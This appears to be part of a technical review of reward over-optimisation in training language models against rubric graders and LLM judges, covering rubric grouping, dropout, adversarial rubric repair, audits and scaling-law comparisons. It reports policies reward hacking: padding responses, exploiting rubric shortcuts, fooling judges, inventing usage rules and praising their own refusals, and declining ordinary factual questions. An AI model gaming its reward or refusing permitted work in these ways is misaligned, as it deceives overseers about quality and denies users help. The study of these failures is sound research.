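Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that how criteria are combined contributes to the loss. The strict all-or-nothing rule is probably not essential, because a version of ProRubric with partial credit for each group worked as well as ProRubric itself, and so did having the grader read the whole checklist and give one overall score. None of these versions gives any criterion a separate reward.

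The researchers conclude that length isn't the cause, because the policy with the lower limit produced responses that were 42% shorter but hardly more appropriate. But those responses averaged 6,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. The only policies that came close to the untrained model's appropriateness had a KL penalty and averaged fewer than 5,000 characters per response. The best compromise among them was ProRubric with a moderate penalty, which scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage.

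The experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* support both its own explanation and Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that the rubrics leave out important faults, although the paper presents its results as an alternative to theirs. Adding one criterion, that the response should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, raised appropriateness by 8.2 points under the weighted sum. Grouping the original criteria raised it by 8.9. The added criterion closely resembles what the appropriateness score measures, so a gain is unsurprising, but it still shows that the rubric was missing something. Using the criterion with ProRubric raised appropriateness further than either change alone.

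ProRubric still leaves appropriateness well below its starting level. It adds up the reward across groups of criteria, so a policy can gain by writing more, and responses grew to 9,800 characters. In comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually preferred the ProRubric policy to the untrained model, while GPT-5.6-luna usually preferred the untrained model. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered only 2.6 of the 11.2 points lost, and rewriting them with ProRubric's method recovered 7.5 on average.

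Supervised fine-tuning did better in medicine than training with any of these rewards. A policy fine-tuned on responses with the best rubric score out of six samples reached 66.3 for appropriateness, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. The rubric was therefore useful for selecting responses, even though optimising against a weighted sum of its criteria did harm. However, fine-tuning lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on a difficult science benchmark by 12 points.

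Other methods limit compensation more directly. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, set the whole reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. *RUBAS* (2026) applies a penalty to a whole category of criteria when a response breaks a non-negotiable one. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) uses a graph of how criteria depend on one another, so a response can't get full credit for a step whose prerequisite it missed.

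Strict rules can leave the policy with little to learn from, because more responses tie. When ProRubric merged all the criteria into a single group, all eight responses received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets. More gradual scores avoid these ties but can distort the weights. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) notes that a grader's scores for met and unmet may be further apart on some criteria than on others. If a grader gives 0.9 for met and 0.1 for unmet on one criterion, but 0.6 and 0.4 on another, meeting the first adds four times as much reward, even when their weights are equal.

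### Errors among the best responses

An omission does more harm if it affects the ranking of the best responses. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows this for the policy that is optimal under a KL penalty of strength λ, which multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/λ), where r is the proxy score. Suppose the proxy score is the response's rank among all the starting policy's responses, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. With λ = 0.1, training multiplies the probability of the top-ranked response relative to a middle-ranked one by about 148. Ranking mistakes near the top therefore affect the trained policy far more than mistakes near the bottom.

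If g(u) is the true rank of the response that the proxy places at rank u, the trained policy's win rate against the starting policy is

win rate = ∫₀¹ g(u) e^(u/λ) du / (λ(e^(1/λ) − 1))

The KL divergence depends only on λ, so proxies with different errors can be compared at the same distance from the starting policy. The table gives the formula's results for a perfect proxy, one that reverses the order of the worst half of responses, and one that reverses the order of the best half.

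| KL (nats) | Perfect proxy | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 2.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

Errors in the worst half of responses soon stop mattering, because the policy rarely produces those responses any more. Errors in the best half make the win rate rise and then fall, as in over-optimisation. The theory assumes that equally good responses always get the same proxy score, so it doesn't cover a policy that gains reward by padding a response without changing its quality.

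Rubrics have trouble ranking the best responses because two good answers can meet all the same criteria and tie. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write rubrics from the prompts alone, then improve them by adding criteria that distinguished between pairs of responses. For one medical prompt, the new criterion required the response to say that the patient needed urgent imaging. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on each version of the rubrics, with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader. GPT-4.1 then compared the policies with Qwen3-8B, a stronger model.

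The table shows how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two responses was better, for pairs written by the stronger and the weaker Qwen model. Ties counted as wrong, so a score below 50% doesn't mean the rubric did worse than guessing. The last column gives the medical policy's win rate.

| Responses used to improve the rubric | Agreement, stronger pairs | Agreement, weaker pairs | Win rate in medicine |
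|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% |
| One pair from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% |
| One pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% |
| Four pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% |
| Four pairs from several strong models | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% |

The second and third rows fit the theory well. Using a pair from the stronger Gemini model made the rubric better on strong responses and slightly worse on weak ones, and the policy improved. The last two rows fit less well, because the policy improved even though agreement on strong responses fell slightly. In longer runs, policies trained on the original rubrics, or on rubrics improved with one pair, peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on rubrics improved with four varied pairs declined much later.

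GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also judged the policies, so the win rates partly measure how well each rubric captured GPT-4.1's own preferences. Scores also rose on HealthBench, whose criteria come from physicians, from 0.300 with the original rubrics to 0.351 with the most refined ones.

Even with better criteria of this kind, rubrics may still reward what responses include more than they penalise what responses should avoid. In an analysis of how the health rubrics changed, 16.7% of the changes required responses to state something explicitly, and only 6.6% added penalties or prohibitions. Zhang and colleagues also kept the weighted average, which they acknowledge isn't the best way to combine criteria, so a response could still make up for failing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones.

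## Whether the reward-model scaling laws carry over to LLM judges

Gao and colleagues claimed that optimising against a scalar reward model first raises and then lowers the gold score, and that a formula with two coefficients describes this curve for reward models of every size. Experiments with LLM judges and rubric graders support much of the first claim but have barely tested the second.

| | Scalar reward models (Gao and colleagues) | LLM judges and rubric graders |
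|---|---|---|
| Gold score | Rises, then falls | Same with answer-only judges; often flat when gold is accuracy; rises late with some reasoning judges |
| Larger grader | Higher, later peak | Usually the same with answer-only judges; less regular with reasoning judges |
| Fitted formula | α and β for each size | No published α or β; one fit of peak ratings against log size |
| Horizontal axis | KL divergence | Mostly training steps |
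| Proxy score | Keeps growing, roughly with √KL | Stops at the top of the scale |
| Equal static quality | Weak evidence of equal robustness | Very different gold scores after training |
| Larger policy | Peaks at about the same KL | No consistent pattern, measured in steps |
| Best-of-n | Gold score falls at large n | No fall up to n = 40 |

### The shape of the curve

The gold score can rise and then fall even when the grader's output isn't a scalar. Liu and colleagues describe the results with their answer-only judges as similar to the 2022 pattern, and the gold score also peaked and declined in several runs with rubric graders.

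The experiments on school mathematics are harder to classify. Accuracy stayed flat or fell while the judges accepted more answers, so Wang says he did not measure over-optimisation in Gao and colleagues' sense. That conclusion partly depends on how the policy produces its answers. Wang's main accuracy figures use greedy decoding, whereas Gao and colleagues' formulas describe the average score of responses sampled from the policy. The accuracy of sampled training answers rose early in 11 of Wang's 12 pairings, then fell. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, the larger policy's accuracy on these answers rose from 51% to 74% by about step 90 before declining.

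Most of Wang's runs therefore show the familiar rise and fall when measured on sampled answers, though greater consistency probably explains most of the early rise. The same run can suggest either over-optimisation or a judge that never helped, depending on which answers the researcher scores.

Neither of Gao and colleagues' formulas can produce the late rise that Liu and colleagues saw with reasoning judges. In both formulas, the slope of the gold curve only decreases as d, the square root of KL, grows, whereas the gold score in Liu and colleagues' runs climbed slowly for 700 steps or more and then sped up. Liu and colleagues plotted the score against steps instead of d, which could distort the curve's shape. But in Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to steps. If the same held for Liu and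 colleagues' policies, plotting against d would not remove the late rise.

Gao and colleagues suggested that policies able to manipulate their graders might go through phase changes, abrupt shifts that break the earlier trends. The policies that Liu and colleagues trained with reasoning judges came to manipulate their graders by inventing usage rules and praising their own refusals.

### Is there a law for judge size?

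Larger judges generally trained better policies, as larger reward models had. A scaling law would also have to say by how much. The nearest attempt is a fit that Raychev and colleagues made to their story runs:

gold rating = b₀ + b₁ log P + b₂ log R

P is the policy's size and R is the judge's size. The gold rating is either a run's peak Elo or the average of its five best snapshots. All three coefficients can differ between answer-only and reasoning judges, so there are six coefficients for 16 runs. The table converts the slopes into Elo points per doubling in size.

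| What doubles | Measure | Answer-only judges | Reasoning judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge size | Peak | 145 | 113 |
| Judge size | Average of five best | 136 | 116 |
| Policy size | Peak | 186 | 113 |
| Policy size | Average of five best | 176 | 119 |

The fit accounts for 95.2% of the variation in the five-snapshot averages, which is less impressive given that it uses three coefficients for only eight runs with each of the two kinds of judge. The typical error is still 51 points, more than the 46-point difference between the runs with 4- and 8-billion-parameter answer-only judges. The formula also assumes that the effects of judge size and policy size are additive, which can't be tested with these runs because either the judge or the policy had 4 billion parameters in every one.

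Raychev and colleagues call these fits descriptive because they ran each configuration only once and used the same gold grader to rate the snapshots and to pick the best ones.

Even a perfect fit of this kind would describe only the height of the peak. Gao and colleagues' α and β also determine how far a policy can move before the gold score peaks and how quickly the score falls afterwards. None of the judge studies publishes values for α and β. Raychev and colleagues fitted some curves against KL but left them in their research archive because they could not fully reconstruct how the KL values had been processed.

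The most recent fitted law, from Aouad and colleagues, again covers scalar reward models. Their theoretical model assumes that the policy learns about quality only from M gold comparisons, so it can gain nothing when M is zero. But in Mahmoud and colleagues' work, the medical policy's gold score rose even though the weak rubric grader, GPT-4o-mini, had not been trained on any of their panel's verdicts. An LLM judge has knowledge from its earlier training, and a scaling law for judges would need a term for that knowledge.

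### Steps instead of KL

Most judge studies plot gold scores against training steps, so readers cannot tell whether a policy that peaked at step 240 in one study had moved more or less than one that peaked at step 460 in another. Even within one study, policies can move at different speeds. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the 6-billion-parameter policy had a lower KL than the 1.2-billion-parameter one after the same number of steps.

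Raychev and colleagues have KL values for many of their runs, but only in files exported for earlier analyses. The plotting code smoothed the values for one set of runs before exporting them, and the processing of the others is only partly known. The files don't record which snapshot each value belongs to, so the researchers matched values to snapshots by their gold ratings, which recovered 752 points. Some of the values are negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence and may come from the processing. Raychev and colleagues publish the plots but don't use them to estimate a safe KL limit.

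Wang measured KL directly in most of his runs, in nats per answer. The smaller policy had moved between 5.0 and 7.3 nats when its fooled fraction against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge reached 0.3. The larger policy had moved between 13.5 and 15.8 nats when it reached the same fraction against the 7-billion-parameter judge. Only two of the four runs with that larger pairing have this measurement.

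These figures show when a policy began to fool its judge, which is a different point from the gold peak. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, the fooled fraction reached 0.3 before the accuracy of sampled answers peaked. A policy can therefore exploit the judge's errors while its sampled answers are still getting more accurate.

Researchers without KL data could plot the gold score against the proxy score instead. But an LLM judge's score has a maximum, so this plot cannot track further optimisation once the proxy score reaches it.

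### Scores with a ceiling

A scalar reward model's score can keep growing, and in Gao and colleagues' runs it eventually grew roughly in proportion to √KL. But the score from a judge that uses a 0–9 scale is capped at 9, and a rubric reward is capped at 1.

The ceiling on judge scores changes what the gap between proxy and gold scores means. Suppose a policy already gets the maximum score of 9 from its training judge and 5 from the gold grader. The gap can then widen only if the gold score falls, so the gap curve is the gold curve upside down. With a scalar reward model, the gap can keep widening while the gold score stays level, because the proxy score can keep rising.

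A lenient judge's acceptance rate also has less room to rise. The judge in Zhou's main experiment accepted 71.6% of answers before training, so the rate could rise by at most 28.4 percentage points. By the end of training, the gap between acceptance and accuracy was close to its upper limit, so a formula in which the gap grows indefinitely would soon stop fitting such a run.

Gao and colleagues also compared the slope of the proxy score with α to estimate how much of the gap between proxy and gold scores came from random error. With a bounded judge, that slope shrinks towards zero near the ceiling regardless of the amount of random error, so the comparison would make sense only early in training.

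Converting acceptance rates to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), removes the ceiling. A rise from 90% to 99% adds 2.4 on this scale, and a rise from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3, although the second is only 0.9 percentage points. Elo ratings work in much the same way. The training judge's rating of one of Raychev and colleagues' policies rose from 1808 to 1971 while the policy's gold score fell. Against an opponent rated 1000, that would raise its expected win rate only from 99.1% to 99.6%.

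Gold scores are often bounded too. Both of Gao and colleagues' formulas eventually predict that the gold score falls without limit, but accuracy can't drop below zero. One of Wang's policies fell from 33% to 2% accuracy, so it could lose only 2 more points. For bounded gold scores, the formulas could hold only over part of a run.

Near the top of a judge's scale, GRPO can keep changing the policy until all the responses in a group get the same score. How often that happens depends on how finely the judge scores. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared graders that marked each criterion true or false with graders that rated it from 0 to 10. Ratings reduced the share of tied response pairs in all eight settings. GRPO can therefore keep changing a policy near the top of a fine-grained judge's scale after it would have stopped with a coarser judge.

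### Static quality

Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with equal validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation, whether that loss came from a larger model or more data. They plotted the loss against the gold score after selecting the best of 1,000 responses and found weak support for the idea.

Results with LLM judges seem to contradict the idea that a more accurate grader produces a better policy. Three of Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges had almost the same agreement with the gold grader, but the policies trained against them ranged from sustained high gold scores to reward hacking. Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges were more accurate than their answer-only judges but usually produced worse policies.

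These experiments varied more factors than Gao and colleagues did in 2022, when all the reward models had the same architecture and training method and differed only in size and amount of data. When judge studies kept the method and model family fixed, static quality was a better guide. Judges with better static scores were also harder to fool within Wang's model families and, broadly, among Liu and colleagues' answer-only judges. The clearest exception is Raychev and colleagues' partly trained reasoning judge, which was more useful for training than a later, more accurate version.

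Changing only the format of a judge's verdicts can also make them less accurate but more useful for training. Zhang and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b rate criteria from 0 to 10 instead of marking them true or false. Its accuracy, measured against the majority verdict of three stronger models, fell in all four settings. But policies trained on the ratings scored higher than those trained on true/false verdicts in seven of eight comparisons, with gpt-oss-120b as the external grader. Several of those gains were no larger than the variation between runs. A plausible explanation for the other gains is that the ratings produced fewer tied scores.

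None of this directly tests Gao and colleagues' hypothesis, because validation loss measures more than accuracy. A reward model is counted as correct whether it gives the better response a 51% or a 99% chance of being better, but its loss is much higher at 51%. Equal loss could still predict equal robustness among judges of the same kind, even though equal agreement clearly doesn't predict it across different kinds.

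### Policy size

Gao and colleagues found that smaller and larger policies over-optimised to about the same extent. Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiments come closest to this result. Their exploitation rate rose by a similar amount for all three policy sizes, although the largest policy's gold score peaked last.

With Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges, the largest policy peaked first, in under half the steps the next largest needed. Comparing the policies by KL instead of steps might widen the disagreement with the 2022 result. If the largest policy's KL also grew less per step, as it did for Gao and colleagues' larger policy, its KL at the peak was an even smaller fraction of the next largest policy's than its step count was.

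In Wang's experiments, the effect of policy size depends on the fooled fraction used as the threshold. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 in an estimated 90 steps, and the smaller one in 192. They reached 0.3 in 45 and 49 steps, with no detectable difference in steps or KL. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy took slightly longer to reach 0.3. Wang's preregistered rule indicated a policy-size effect only with the strong judge, but he rejected that conclusion because the effect disappeared at the lower threshold.

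For LLM judges, there isn't yet a consistent policy-size result to set beside the one from 2022.

### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n should be the easiest way to test the reward-model scaling formula on an LLM judge, because it needs no policy training and researchers can calculate KL from n. But most studies of best-of-n with LLM judges report how well the judge chooses at only one value of n.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. He checked its choices against stored reference scores, using a measure called recovery:

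recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best choice − quality of a random choice)

Each quality is an average over prompts. If the best responses averaged 0.90 and random ones 0.74, a judge whose choices averaged 0.82 would have a recovery of 50%. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. It picked the best of four responses on 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

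GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts, so a judge could get a fair overall correlation just by giving higher scores on prompts that had received good answers, without being able to rank the answers to any one prompt. GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt, which may be another reason why static agreement predicts training results poorly.

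Ties made selection worse. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and it scored both responses the same in 66.5% of pairs. Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare the responses directly in 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The recovery figures were raised by 500 easy pairs that included a deliberately unhelpful response. Gains were less consistent in stricter tests with four responses.

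Low recovery isn't the same as over-optimisation. GPT-5's choices were still better than random ones, and because n was fixed at 4, the test couldn't show whether quality falls as n increases. The same limitation applies to *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tested judges of research agents. The judges were less accurate when they had to pick a verified reference from among four to seven flawed alternatives than when they scored single pairs. Some loss is inevitable in this test, since a judge that is right on 90% of independent pairs would prefer the reference to all of five alternatives only 59% of the time. Zhou's best-of-n test on programming problems also used only one value of n, 16.

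Zhang and colleagues had two judges, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, choose among n responses, with n set to 4, 8, 20 or 40, and used gpt-oss-120b to grade the choices. The average gain over a single response rose from 7.8 points out of 100 at n = 4 to 17.2 at n = 40, with no sign of a fall.

Under Gao and colleagues' formula, dividing the best-of-n gain by d leaves α − βd, which should shrink as n grows if β is positive. The result is 9.8 at n = 4, where d is 0.80, and 10.4 at n = 40, where d is 1.65. The gains therefore grew slightly faster than √KL, and these figures give no estimate of where a peak might be. Both are averages over different settings, so they can't show that β is zero for any particular judge.

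A peak could easily lie beyond the tested range. Forty samples correspond to only 2.7 nats, while Gao and colleagues tested up to about 10. Matching that distance would take about 60,000 responses per prompt, each graded by an LLM. The external grader also used rubrics, so its scores would not have shown a fall in quality caused by something the rubrics left out.

Zhang and colleagues also tested beam search, which Gao and colleagues had left for future work. In this method, the judge repeatedly selects promising partial responses, and the policy continues them. Beam search lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on science questions from 55.1 to 40.5 with gpt-oss-20b as the judge and the smallest search. Over-optimisation is an unlikely cause, because larger searches did better, reaching 51.0 with the same judge. Judging an unfinished response may be harder than judging a complete one.

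## Finding the turning point and delaying it

No one has published values of α and β for an LLM judge, so a developer can't calculate where the gold score will peak, and the training reward doesn't show the peak either. Researchers have therefore looked for other signs that a policy has passed its peak, and for changes to training that raise the peak, delay it or reduce the decline that follows.

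### Warning signs that need no gold grader

Ideally, a developer could predict over-optimisation before training. In Wang's experiments, a judge's AUC on the starting policy's responses gave some indication of how thoroughly the policy would fool it, but his blind test of this predictor covered only three judges and was inconclusive. Ranking judges also doesn't identify the step at which to stop training.

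Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure for use during training that needs only the policy and the rubrics. They call it the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's system prompt and sample ten responses to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate each response's probability under the same policy, once with the rubric in the prompt and once without:

gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric)

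Suppose the average log-probability is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.7 with it. The gap is −0.2, so removing the rubric multiplies the probability of a typical token by e^(−0.2), or about 0.82. The gap moves towards zero as the responses the policy writes without the rubric become more like those it writes with the rubric in the prompt. If the policy starts learning tricks that earn credit only from a weak grader, the responses it writes without the rubric should stop becoming more like those it writes with it.

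The gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97 in the four main runs. But two curves that both climb for much of a run will correlate strongly even if they turn at different times, so the position of the peak is a better test. In all four runs, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the gap peaked mid-run and then levelled off or reversed. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b, it kept closing until the last checkpoint. The pattern was the same for policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

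Misjudging the turning point by 100 steps can still matter. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's score was the same at steps 250 and 350, so stopping 100 steps late would not have lowered it. But stopping 100 steps early could have lowered it as much as training on to step 450.

The measure also can't detect faults that the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, the gap kept narrowing until the end, so a developer relying on it would have continued training. Yet judges who weren't shown a rubric preferred the untrained model's responses to the final policy's.

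Less varied output may be another warning sign. In the science runs of Yang and colleagues, the ordinary policy's late responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit. The policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, averaged 0.295 over steps 300 to 600, compared with 0.347 for a policy whose gold score fell less. Length and entropy are easy to log, but single-step entropy is noisy, and the researchers did not test either as a stopping rule.

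A developer can also ask questions for which the right behaviour is known in advance. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, did this with Qwen3 and Llama policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters. Their training graders were scalar reward models, not LLM judges. One set of questions was about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist, so the honest response was to admit being unable to verify them. The Qwen policy invented details in 83% of cases before training and 97% after training against a Qwen reward model.

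After training against a Llama reward model, the same policy invented details in only 17% of cases, but it left 67% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10%, typically explaining how to look the answer up. The first test alone would make the policy seem more honest, so a developer would need both tests to see the problem. The researchers kept only the last checkpoint of each run, so the tests don't show when either behaviour began.

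### Limiting how far the policy moves

Liu and colleagues left a KL penalty out of their main runs because it hadn't improved their results. Adding one to training with an answer-only judge didn't prevent the collapse.

This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty has about the same effect as stopping early. A weak penalty still lets the policy move past the peak, but more slowly, while a strong one may hold it back before it has gained much. A developer therefore still needs to know roughly where the peak is to choose the right strength.

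The penalty looks more useful in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Their gold grader was the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models, and they put the gold and proxy scores on a common scale. Proxy scores rose steadily, while gold scores rose and then levelled off. In one run with a Qwen policy and a Qwen proxy, the gold score peaked at step 370 and stayed about flat until the run ended at step 600.

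They summarise each run by the share of the proxy gain without a matching gold gain, which they call the capture index:

capture index = 1 − (gain in gold score / gain in proxy score)

If the proxy score rises by 2 standard deviations and the gold score by 1.2, the index is 0.4. In the run just described, the index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. The final average ranged from 0.41 to 0.66 across combinations of policy and proxy.

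The researchers attribute the plateau to their KL penalty. With a penalty coefficient of 0.001, the gold score fell by 0.067 standard deviations after its peak, compared with at most 0.007 with coefficients of 0.01 and 0.05. One would expect a stronger penalty to reduce the fall, but these are small falls in single runs. The penalty also didn't keep the policies very close to their starting points. With the usual coefficient of 0.005, they had moved between 112 and 261 nats by the end.

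### Hiding part of the rubric

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcuts at every step. If several rubrics ask for a well-organised answer, a policy can learn one bulleted template that earns the credit on all of them. Rubric dropout, the method of Yang and colleagues, makes such shortcuts less reliable by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each step:

reward = (weights of kept criteria that the response meets) / (weights of all kept criteria)

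At least three criteria always remain. All 16 responses to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, because scores from different subsets would not be comparable. The method needs no extra grading, since the judge already grades every criterion in one call.

Dropout makes some rewards noisier than others without changing which responses do better on average. Suppose one response leads its group by 6 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of six criteria. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being left out, both responses have an average lead of 3 points, but the first response's lead is either 0 or 6 (standard deviation 3), while the second's usually stays close to 3 (standard deviation about 1.2). Training should therefore favour broad improvements more consistently than gains on one criterion. The researchers offer this as an intuition and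 have not shown that it explains their results.

Qwen3 policies were trained on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policies' responses to prompts from two other benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA, whose criteria had not appeared in training. The table gives these gold scores as percentages, with late scores averaged over steps 400 to 600.

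| Policy and subject | Peak, full rubric | Late score, full rubric | Late score, about 30% hidden | Late score, about 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8 billion, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
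| 1.7 billion, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout gave a higher late score in 11 of the 12 comparisons and the same score in the other, but it had little effect on the peak. The three largest science policies all peaked near step 200. By step 600, their gold scores had fallen by 21.5 points with the full rubric, 18.0 with about 30% of it hidden and 16.4 with about 50% hidden.

With the largest policies, the benefit was greatest on criteria about substance. When about half the rubric was hidden, the share of comparison criteria met in science rose from 41.9% to 55.9%, and the share of context-awareness criteria met in medicine from 31.3% to 44.0%. The share of communication criteria met in medicine barely changed.

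On the training prompts, the largest policies' rewards stayed within about 1.5 points of those in the runs without dropout. These rewards come from GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, so the quality of responses to those prompts could still have fallen.

Nearly every result comes from a single run. In the only repeated setting, the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with half the rubric hidden scored 26.2 in the run shown above and 23.1 in another, slightly below the 23.2 it scored without dropout. The science gains for the largest policy are more convincing because they are about twice as large as the difference between those two runs.

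Some rubrics repeat a requirement in different words, so hiding one copy leaves another that still rewards the same shortcut. With three copies and a 50% dropout rate, independent dropout hides all of them only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similarly worded criteria as a block, which hides them all 50% of the time. This raised the late gold score by 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout. But the largest gain was in the repeated medical setting, where the other pair of runs showed a loss of 1.1 points.

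Hiding too much of the rubric is harmful. In the medical runs with the largest policy, hiding 60% of it lowered the late score by 0.5 points. Instead giving more weight to criteria on which responses to the same prompt differed lowered the score by 1.2 points. This may have put more pressure on the criteria that the policy was already learning to exploit.

### Repairing the rubric before training

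Dropout leaves the wording of the rubric unchanged. Grouping the criteria changes how they add up, but it doesn't add a requirement that the rubric lacks. A different team, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, tried to find missing or vague requirements before training begins. Their method, RubricArmor, alternates two steps:

- **Attack.** One language model writes a response that should meet every criterion but has a serious defect. The attack counts only if the rubric grader gives the response full marks and a separate judge confirms that the defect makes it substantially worse.
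- **Repair.** Another model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad response now loses marks and a reviewer approves the changes.

In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital, so the response gets full marks until a new criterion covers the continent. The process runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after several rounds without an accepted revision.

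On nine sets of response pairs with known preferences, the repaired rubrics chose the better response 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt and 74.0% for the best competing method, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in *Chasing the Tail*. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing an actual bad response.

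These are only static tests, so the researchers also trained three policies on 2,000 prompts and compared the policies on public benchmarks. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4.1 compared each policy's responses with a baseline model's.

| Policy | Untrained | Rubric written directly | Best competing method | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 15.6% | 18.2% | 22.8% | 24.3% |
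| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 28.9% | 30.2% | 32.4% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 40.0% | 41.7% | 42.2% | 42.4% |

RubricArmor did best on 13 of 15 measures across the three benchmarks, though its lead over the best alternative was sometimes very small. The benchmark scores describe only the finished policies, so they don't show whether a gold score peaked later or fell less. Yang and colleagues say they have indirect evidence that the method reduces reward hacking.

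GPT-4.1 is also an imperfect reference, since Liu and colleagues' policies fooled it. RubricArmor may miss strategies like theirs, because its attacks come from a prompted model rather than a policy trained against the grader for hundreds of steps. Mistakes by the judge that confirms defects can also end up in the repaired rubric.

### Auditing some of the rewards

A developer who can't afford a strong grader for every response could use it for a few. Wang and colleagues tested this with a Qwen policy and a Qwen reward model as the proxy. Each response had a fixed probability of an audit, so audits happened at random throughout training. Responses without an audit received the proxy score. For an audited response, the reward was

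reward = gold score − fine × (excess of the proxy score over the gold score, beyond a tolerance)

with no fine if the excess was within the tolerance. The researchers set the tolerance so that about 10% of the starting policy's responses would exceed it.

They varied how often audits happened and how large the fines were, keeping the audit probability times the fine equal to 1. In an invented example, a response has a proxy score of 3 and a gold score of 1, and the tolerance is 1, so the proxy score exceeds the gold score by 1 point more than the tolerance. A 20% chance of an audit with a fine of 5 gives an average reward of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (1 − 5) = 1.6. A 2% chance with a fine of 50 gives 0.98 × 3 + 0.02 × (1 − 50) = 1.96. The expected fine is the same in both cases, but more frequent audits lower the average reward because they replace the proxy score with the gold score more often.

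Because the gold grader now affected the reward, the researchers needed another check. Two Gemma 4 models, from a family not used elsewhere in the experiment, compared the final policy's responses with the starting policy's on 300 prompts.

| Responses audited | Fine | Win rate over starting policy | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 0.21 |
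| 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 0.11 |
| 5% | None | 68.0% | 0.37 |
| 8.2%, targeted | 20 | 73.1% | 0.05 |
| All | None | 75.7% | −0.26 |

Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. Each tenfold increase in audit frequency raised the win rate by 3.9 points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Most of the gain came between audit rates of 2% and 5%. Going from 5% to 20% added only half a point and took about 46,000 extra calls to the gold grader, since a run produced about 307,000 responses.

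Rare audits halved the capture index but hardly changed the win rate. The index is no longer an independent measure under audits, because the policy learns partly from the gold scores used to calculate it. Without the Gemma judges, the rare audits would have looked much more successful.

Large penalties may have worked badly because the training algorithm compared each response's reward with the others in its group but didn't divide the difference by the group's standard deviation. A few penalised responses could therefore dominate an update. GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, so in a group of eight, no reward can be more than about 2.6 standard deviations below the average, however large the penalty. The advantage of mild penalties might therefore be smaller with GRPO, or take a different form.

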